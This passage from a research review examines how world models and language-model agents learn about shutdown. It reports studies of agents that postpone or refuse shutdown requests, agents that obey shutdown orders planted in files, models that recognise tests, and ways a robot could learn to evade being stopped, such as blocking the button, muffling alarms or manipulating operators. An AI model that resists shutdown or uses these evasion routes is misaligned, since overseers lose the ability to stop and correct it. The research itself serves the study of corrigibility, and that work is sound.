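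Xu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary failures would work as well as failures from altered replays. They ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 ordinary failures, more than 60 per cent of them on two of the ten tasks. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered replays. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful replays and the same number of training steps. The average gap between the predicted values of successes and failures was 0.014 with the ordinary failures and 0.124 with the altered replays. Training on ordinary failures also reduced optimism, but partly by lowering the predicted values of successes.

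This is good evidence for altered replays, with two reservations. The two sets of failures differed in type and timing as well as in their shared starts, so Xu and colleagues do not credit the shared starts alone. The test also favours CureWM, because the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration as its training data.

Xu and colleagues tested a second kind of model, which predicted video of a real robot arm moving a cup. They measured whether each predicted ending looked more like the recorded success or the recorded failure. Across two evaluations, the comparison model predicted success-like endings for 27 of 30 failing actions, and the repaired model, CureWM, did so for 10 of 30. CureWM had trained on 145 trajectories and the comparison model on 31, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement. In the first evaluation, three people who did not know which model had made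 each video judged 8 of 15 failing actions to look successful before the repair and none after it. Repairing the model on the cup task did not help with the task of picking up a cube.

Better predictions have not yet led to better control. Across the four LIBERO suites, the arm completed 96.6 per cent of tasks after the repair and 96.8 per cent after ordinary extra training. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, 5,000 steps of training on altered grasps cut successful drawer openings from 28 out of 30 to 17. After 20,000 steps, 26 succeeded. The network that makes the predictions also chooses the arm's actions, so it may have learned to imitate some of the failures. When Xu and colleagues left failed actions out of the training for choosing actions, successes at 5,000 steps rose from 17 to 20 for the drawer and from 23 to 30 for closing a double door. A designer who adds botched stops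 to a robot's training data should keep the policy from copying them.

### The same start, with and without a press

CureWM did not involve a stop button, but its design carries over easily. The designer picks a moment from ordinary driving, say the robot halfway up a ramp with its fork raised, and runs it four times from the same start:

- nobody presses the button, and the robot carries on;
- somebody presses it, and the robot cuts the power at once;
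- somebody presses it, and the robot lowers its load before cutting the power;
- somebody presses it, and the robot ignores it.

The first two runs differ in the button's position, so a predictor that ignores the button can no longer fit the data. Comparing the second and third shows which way of stopping is better on a ramp. The fourth should be run in a simulator or on a fenced test track. It records the agent continuing to work after a press, which is data that both Holtman's version of the compensation and Hudson's transformation need.

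The runs also supply both values that the compensation needs at that start. One run of each kind is not enough to determine these values, because a brake that slips half the time may hold on the first try. A hundred starts with four two-minute runs each would take about 13 hours of robot time. Doing each run five times would take almost three days.

The uneven results of CureWM suggest choosing starting conditions that cover everything that can make a stop fail, including steep slopes, high loads and wet floors. They also suggest keeping successful stops in the data, because a model trained mostly on failed ones may predict that every stop will go badly, and compensation based on that prediction can be too large.

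### Failures from physics simulators

Two other projects from 2026 add simulated failures to a world model's training data and measure the effect. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a world model for testing robot policies without a robot. The policy acts, the model predicts the next camera views and joint positions, and the policy acts again. If the model predicts successful lifts where the robot would have missed the grasp, bad policies look good.

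To prevent this, Wang and colleagues replayed successful grasps in a physics simulator from the recorded start, with the gripper shifted slightly to one side. The object could move freely, so contact and gravity determined the result. A replay counted as a missed grasp only if the object rose less than a set height of at most 5 centimetres. These failures made up 10 per cent of the data in the last round of fine-tuning, and the rest came from the real robot.

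They then compared predicted and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. Adding the simulated failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the fitted lines show a clearer effect. For a policy with a real success rate of 10 per cent, the line predicts 26 per cent without the failures and about 19 per cent with them. These results rest on only 12 pairs of policy and task, and even the better model still overestimates how often weak policies succeed. They do suggest that simulated failures can correct a model of a real robot, and a designer would want simulated stops to do the same.

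In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by disturbing the simulator (adding noise to the controls, moving objects and scripting errors) and by running half-trained policies, whose mistakes tend to be subtler. They trained the model on successes and failures together, then matched segments of successful episodes with the most similar-looking failures of the same task, near the moment of failure. An additional loss pushed the model's predictions for each pair apart. They used the finished model to help train a policy, but not to run it.

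On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the policy succeeded 80.1 per cent of the time without a world model. Success rose to 82.4 per cent with a world model trained only on successes, 83.0 per cent when failures were added, and 85.7 per cent when failures were compared with matched successes. Most of the benefit of failures therefore came from pairing them with similar successes. This agrees with CureWM, although Liu and colleagues matched separate episodes by appearance rather than replaying them from a shared start.

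Unlike CureWM, WorldGuide reports better control, but the gain on a real robot was small. WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 for the best comparison policy. Liu and colleagues also cut failed episodes short when the robot began retrying, so that repeated attempts would not dominate the data. A designer collecting shutdown data should instead keep what follows the failure.

### Can a model generate its own missing data?

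A world model can also generate failures itself, without a simulator. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the failures generated by their video model, Prophet, as realistic and precise. Their example videos show failed grasps, contorted arms and collisions with the wrong objects. If a model can generate accurate failures after seeing only successes, the lack of shutdown data matters much less.

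The published evidence does not establish that Prophet can generate accurate failures after training only on successes. The videos look plausible, but they were compared only by eye, and Yang and colleagues found that plausible videos can still show success for actions that should fail. Prophet may also have been trained on some failures, because its training data for at least one LIBERO test included episodes generated by a policy. Training robot policies inside Prophet raised their success rates by 5 to 17 per cent on public benchmarks and by 24 to 30 per cent on a real arm. This shows that the generated episodes are useful overall, but not that the failures in them are accurate.

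A more basic objection is that generated data are circular. Suppose the robot's model wrongly gives a stop on a ramp a 90 per cent chance of being clean, when the true figure is one in twelve. If it generates 10,000 stops, about 9,000 will be clean. A new model trained on them will learn the same wrong rate, and a statistician who mistook these stops for real ones would calculate a 95 per cent interval from 89.4 to 90.6 per cent. Five models trained on these stops would also agree closely, which would weaken the ensemble's warning of uncertainty.

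Young's hidden fact J, such as whether the brake holds once the power is off, makes the objection exact. The generated stops depend on J only through the data that trained the model:

J → training data → model → generated stops

No step in such a chain can add information about J, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. So if the training data contain no information about the brake, the generated stops contain none either, however many there are.

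The objection is weaker than it seems, because "training data" includes everything the model has learned from. Prophet trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots before it was used with a new one, and some of what it learned about slipping and falling may carry over. Generated data can also improve a policy without adding any facts, since the policy may not yet make good use of what the model has learned. For instance, Nguyen and Lee improved a trained policy by fine-tuning it on episodes from their own world model. Similarly, if the model already predicts correctly that a raised load slides, practice inside the model could teach the robot to lower its load before stopping.

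Correcting the model itself requires something outside it to check the generated data. CureWM does this by running every altered sequence. Xu and colleagues also tested the method without this check, labelling all the altered replays as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism on the training failures fell to 10 per cent, below the full method's 17 per cent, but the average value for successful actions also dropped to 0.147. On new examples, the gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the full method.

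Prophet's checks are less independent. On LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues ran the same actions in a physics simulator and in Prophet, then trained a judge to predict from Prophet's video whether the actions had succeeded in the simulator. If an action fails in the simulator but succeeds in the video, the judge has to learn to label an apparent success as a failure, which is possible only if the video contains some sign of the simulator failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting rewards are noisy. For the real arm, a general-purpose vision-language model was given 20 frames of each generated video and voted five times on whether the task had succeeded. This can check what happens in the video, but not whether the real arm would have done the same.

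A written description can also bring in outside knowledge. Nguyen and Lee's world model takes a short manual as input along with the game it is predicting, and matches each sentence to an object on the screen. In several tests, policies trained in it handled new games and wording better than earlier methods. Nguyen and Lee give the example of a person telling a cargo robot that the floor is slippery, so objects it pushes will slide faster than usual. An engineer could similarly write that the brake slips on slopes when the power is off. However, the new games mostly recombined ideas from training, so a model trained without any examples of stops may be unable to connect that sentence to anything it has learned.

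A physics simulator is also an outside source, but only as far as its physics is right. If an engineer has set the simulated brake to hold on every slope, all the simulated stops will be clean, and a model trained on them will be as wrong as before. A few real stops can expose an error that large. If the simulator gives a 90 per cent rate of clean stops on a ramp and that rate is correct, the chance of at most one clean stop in five is about 1 in 2,000. If the true rate is one in twelve, that chance is about 94 per cent. Smaller errors take many more real stops to find. Telling a true rate of 80 per cent from a simulated 90 per cent would take around 70 on that ramp.

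## Do staged shutdowns prepare an agent for real ones?

Staged shutdowns cannot cover every place where somebody may later stop the robot, so the designer has to know whether what the robot learns from them applies in new situations. CureWM's results on this were mixed for robot arms, and uncertainty estimates often become less reliable under distribution shift. The closest experiments on shutdown itself use language models that act as agents by writing commands and reading the results.

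The warehouse robot learns about shutdown only from a short log of its own stops. A language-model agent also has few recorded shutdowns of its own, but its training text covers shutdown at length, including in safety research and stories in which people lose control of AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the possibility that such text shapes how agents expect AIs to behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Two agents trained on different text might therefore learn different things from the same staged shutdown.

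The studies below measure what an agent does when somebody asks it to stop or lets it influence when it stops. None measures how accurately the agent predicts what follows a shutdown, so they are only indirect evidence about world models.

### Shutdown requests inserted into recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turn recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests in *ShutdownMod*. They cut a recording short, add a shutdown request, and ask the model being tested to respond. The six requests are a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needs the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent has nearly used up its text allowance. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check the request's digital signature against a trusted operator's key.

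The recordings come from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains bugs to fix in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks; and *SWE-chat*, which contains the developer sessions described earlier. Combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six requests, ten cutting points and seven models gave 63,000 tests. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or issued further task commands. Overall non-compliance rates were 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on *SWE-chat*.

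| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's rise from 0.9 to 11.7 per cent is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks, since the 95 per cent intervals are 0.6 to 1.2 and 9.5 to 13.9. But the settings differ in more than their tasks. On SWE-bench, the request replaced the latest output the model would have read, while on Terminal-Bench it appeared below that output. The answer formats also differed, and the scoring rule for Terminal-Bench could count a command that merely waits as non-compliance. Any of these differences could explain part of the rise.

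The wording that a model resists also depends on the setting. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5 per cent of production-incident requests and 3.5 per cent of plain orders to stop. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with 5.6 per cent of incident requests and 18.2 per cent of plain orders. A tester who tried only one wording in one setting could easily miss the combination that fails. The 18.2 per cent probably overstates Qwen's resistance, because in nearly half of the non-compliant replies to plain orders on SWE-chat, almost all of them Qwen's, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

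Timing also affected the rates. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 per cent in the first tenth of the recordings to 2.9 per cent in the last, mostly because the model stopped calling the requests suspicious. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent over the same range.

Four models complied or gave no decision in every *SWE-chat* test. Their true rates of resistance may still be above zero, because the thousands of responses come from only 50 sessions. By the rule for events that have not yet happened, any of these models could resist at least one of the 60 requests in up to 5.8 per cent of such sessions.

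Biyani and colleagues evaluated these models but did not train them, so their results show that behaviour varies between settings, not that training in one setting failed to transfer to another. The high rate of stopping fits Thorstad's view that agents can infer from related cases that they should honour a shutdown request, but this support is weak because the models may have met many such requests in training.

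When these tests declared a stop, the test software also only blocked all task commands, without ending any running process. All the tasks were software work with a goal given in the prompt, so the results do not cover an agent that resists shutdown because of a goal it acquired in training.

### Signed, unsigned and planted requests

An agent may ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. On Terminal-Bench, suspicion was the most common stated reason for not complying, appearing in 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses. On that benchmark, Qwen failed to comply 1.8 per cent of the time when it had confirmed the request's signature, and 28.7 per cent of the time otherwise. The models chose whether to check the signature, so checking may not have caused the difference.

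On *SWE-chat*, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had learned that the request was genuine. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, Kimi took the warning about its text allowance as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

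Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran the two benchmarks with plain, unsigned requests. They report that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5 per cent in those runs, compared with 11.7 per cent with signatures. The two figures use different scoring. An empty or malformed reply counts as non-compliance in the unsigned runs, but as no decision in the signed ones. The share of responses that did not register a stop is a fairer comparison, and it follows from the published outcomes:

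| Model, on Terminal-Bench | No stop, signed | No stop, unsigned | Stops on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

On this measure, six of the seven models still stopped more often with signatures, but Qwen's failures fell by about half rather than by three quarters. DeepSeek, the exception, stopped much less often. A fifth of its signed responses registered no decision, and some of those may have been attempts to stop in the wrong format. The unsigned runs are also much smaller, with about 300 responses per model on each benchmark.

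The last column covers shutdown requests that the researchers planted in files and query results the agent read during its task. Obeying these requests is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake for the warehouse robot to shut down because a parcel's label said "stop". Gemini, which almost always obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored all the planted requests and many of the genuine ones. Training an agent to stop whenever it reads the word "shutdown" would raise its score on most staged tests, but it would also let anyone who can edit a file it reads switch it off.

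A signature check could in principle fix both faults, but these experiments do not fully test this. The planted requests appeared only in the runs without signatures. In the two signed benchmarks, every completed check confirmed the request, so no agent had to decide what to do about a forgery.

### Recognising a test

Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average for *SWE-chat* rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 with it, so adding a shutdown request made an ordinary session look much more like a test. The average rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for SWE-bench and stayed at about 0.97 for Terminal-Bench. Real deployment transcripts in a separate collection scored 0.81, about the same as the *SWE-chat* tests. The model under test may have been better or worse at recognizing a test than these outside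 judges.

If an agent can tell staged shutdowns from real ones, the staged data describe a different event from the one it needs to predict. Suppose testers always wear yellow vests when they press a robot's shutdown button. The robot's world model can then learn that a press by someone in a vest leads to a clean stop, without changing its prediction for any other press. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognition can bias a test in either direction, since some models may behave well when watched and others may behave badly when they think nothing is at stake. Recognition may be hard to prevent in the most serious cases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models probably do not yet work on many high-stakes tasks, so a model given one has reason to suspect a test. More realistic staging does help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*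 (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognition 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use, while the rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times the real ones. The absence of such signs does not rule out recognition, since *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge of tests may make a model act more safely even when it never mentions them. In the robot's case, its usual supervisors should press the button during ordinary shifts, without vests.

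### Training agents to be neutral about when they stop

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents on staged shutdowns and test them in new settings. They want an agent that has no preference about when it is shut down, but still prefers good work to bad among runs of the same length. They count an agent as having no preference if it chooses at random between a shorter and a longer run.

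The hope is that, when outcomes are uncertain, such an agent will add up the expected results for each possible stopping time and ignore how likely each stopping time is. Suppose a supervisor may stop the warehouse robot at noon, after 40 parcels, or at six, after 80. Parking a pallet in front of the button makes the noon stop less likely and reduces the total by three parcels either way. The robot compares 40 + 80 = 120 without the pallet to 37 + 77 = 114 with it, and leaves the button alone. It needs no compensation and no estimate of the chance of a press, but it still has to predict what it will have achieved by each stopping time. The rule covers only options that leave the same stopping times possible, so it doesn't apply to a pallet that rules out the noon stop completely.

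To train for neutrality, Cullen and colleagues put agents in gridworlds with coins to collect. Every run ends in a shutdown after a set number of steps, and pressing a button delays it. The agent plays the same map many times in a row, and on run i a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a number below 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it a third time and 1.11 times for switching to the short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

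Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning methods on 976 maps and tested them on 200 maps with designs the agents had never seen. Their neutrality score is 0 if an agent always chooses the same episode length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two lengths. On the new maps, ordinary agents scored 0 and agents trained for neutrality scored 0.75 and 0.77. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. On familiar maps, the ordinary agents did better with one method and slightly worse with the other. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduces overfitting.

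Training on more varied maps made neutrality transfer much better to new ones. In shorter runs with one of the methods, agents trained on 34 maps scored 0.85 for neutrality on those maps and 0.52 on new ones. After the researchers added rotated, mirrored and shifted copies of the same 34 maps, the scores were 0.80 and 0.81. A high score on the training maps therefore did not mean that agents would be neutral on new ones. This is the most direct evidence so far that staged shutdowns need varied surroundings, although the new maps still had the same coins, walls and buttons.

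Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the choice. They tested it on 1,000 more in which the coins were worth more than any in training, which is a mild distribution shift because the questions were otherwise identical. The ordinary version pressed the delay button every time. The trained version pressed it 436 times out of 1,000 and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen.

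A further test, closer to real resistance, let the model either leave a human overseer alone or influence when the overseer would shut it down. In the example given, leaving the overseer alone earned 21 coins if the shutdown came early and 46 if it came late. Influencing the overseer earned only 8 or 30, but made a late shutdown likely enough to raise the expected total from 23.5 to 24.5. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer on 91 of 100 such prompts, and the neutral model on 47.

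The drop is large, but 47 per cent is close to what random choice would give, and training had just taught this model to choose at random between two options. An agent that followed the intended rule would compare 21 + 46 = 67 with 8 + 30 = 38 and never influence the overseer. So the model may have learned to randomise without learning the rule. Cullen and colleagues leave direct tests of the rule to later work. They also acknowledge that robust neutrality may be as hard to train as good values, though they expect it to be easier because anyone can see how long an agent ran.

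Studies of other behavior suggest that the choice of training scenarios matters. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve the model's score on a separate alignment assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. If the same holds for shutdown, training an agent on the six requests in *ShutdownMod* would mainly make that test unreliable. More encouragingly, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios from areas such as health and education and report improvements well outside those areas. The traits they trained included corrigibility, but their summary gives no separate result for shutdown.

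### Could shutdown data teach evasion?

All these efforts to supply shutdown data may help a robot stop safely, but the robot may also learn from the data how to avoid being stopped. A robot cannot plan to block its shutdown button if its world model was trained without examples of a blocked button. The paired runs proposed earlier include one in which the robot ignores a press and goes on earning points.

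The online post *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* describes an agent that is safe partly because of what is missing from its data. One player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. A supervisor shuts the player down in 1 per cent of games, which cancels the score, and the player can disconnect the shutdown button at no cost. An agent that maximises its score should disconnect the button at once. The post instead considers an agent that predicts what a high-scoring player would do and then does it. By Bayes' rule,

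P(disconnect | high score) ∝ P(high score | disconnect) · P(disconnect)

Suppose 1 per cent of recorded players disconnect the button, and doing so raises their chance of a high score from 49.5 to 50 per cent. Then about 1.01 per cent of the high scorers disconnected it. An agent that imitates the high scorers will almost always leave the button alone, although it plays well.

Commenters on the post reply that this protection is fragile. One changes the game so that the supervisor may press the button at any step. If the chance of a press is 1 per cent per step and a high score takes 500 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of players with a working button last long enough to reach one. About 60 per cent of the high scorers would then have disconnected the button. The same commenter argues that an agent asked for a score higher than any in its data could infer that it has to disconnect the button,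 as long as the data show the effect of shutdowns.

Another commenter considers repeated training, in which each new agent imitates the previous agent's most successful games. Disconnecting the button gives a slight advantage, so it becomes slightly more common each round. In the original game, the odds of disconnecting it grow by about 1 per cent per round, so half the players would disconnect it after about 460 rounds. In the 500-step version, one round is enough. Rare shutdowns slow this process but do not stop it. The author accepts that the example depends on how the training data are structured, and suggests making the agent favour its most likely action, which would make disconnecting even rarer.

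An agent may also learn to evade shutdowns without seeing an example of evasion. Suppose testers have trained the warehouse robot to stand still whenever an alarm sounds, and it has learned from ordinary work that a parcel leaning on its microphone muffles sound. A good world model can combine these facts to predict that the robot will hear no more alarms if the microphone is covered. If an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of sounding and would lose the robot 20 points, covering the microphone avoids an average loss of 6 points, so the robot would cover it if the penalty were only 3 points.

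However, an agent that is safe only because it doesn't know how to prevent shutdown stops being safe once it learns. A colleague might accidentally leave a pallet in front of the shutdown button, and the robot could learn from that one afternoon that nobody presses a blocked button. This would probably happen after the designers had finished testing. A language-model agent never had the protection of ignorance, since it has read about people disabling switches. The robot without shutdown data also still drops its load when somebody stops it.

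The objection is stronger for some records than for others. The robot can learn how to stop from a film of the brake slipping on a ramp, but it learns almost nothing about how to prevent a press. A record of when supervisors press the button is more useful for evasion, because the robot can use it to work out which aisles to avoid. The runs in which the robot ignores a press are the most sensitive, because they show what resisting is worth. But Holtman's compensation and Hudson's transformation, which could remove the incentive to resist, both depend on those runs. A designer can withhold them from the planner until the compensation is in place. If the plan and the compensation then use the same model, the robot gains nothing by acting on what it has learned.

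Checking that the robot has no use for this knowledge requires a different kind of staged test. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. They propose putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it before any request arrives.
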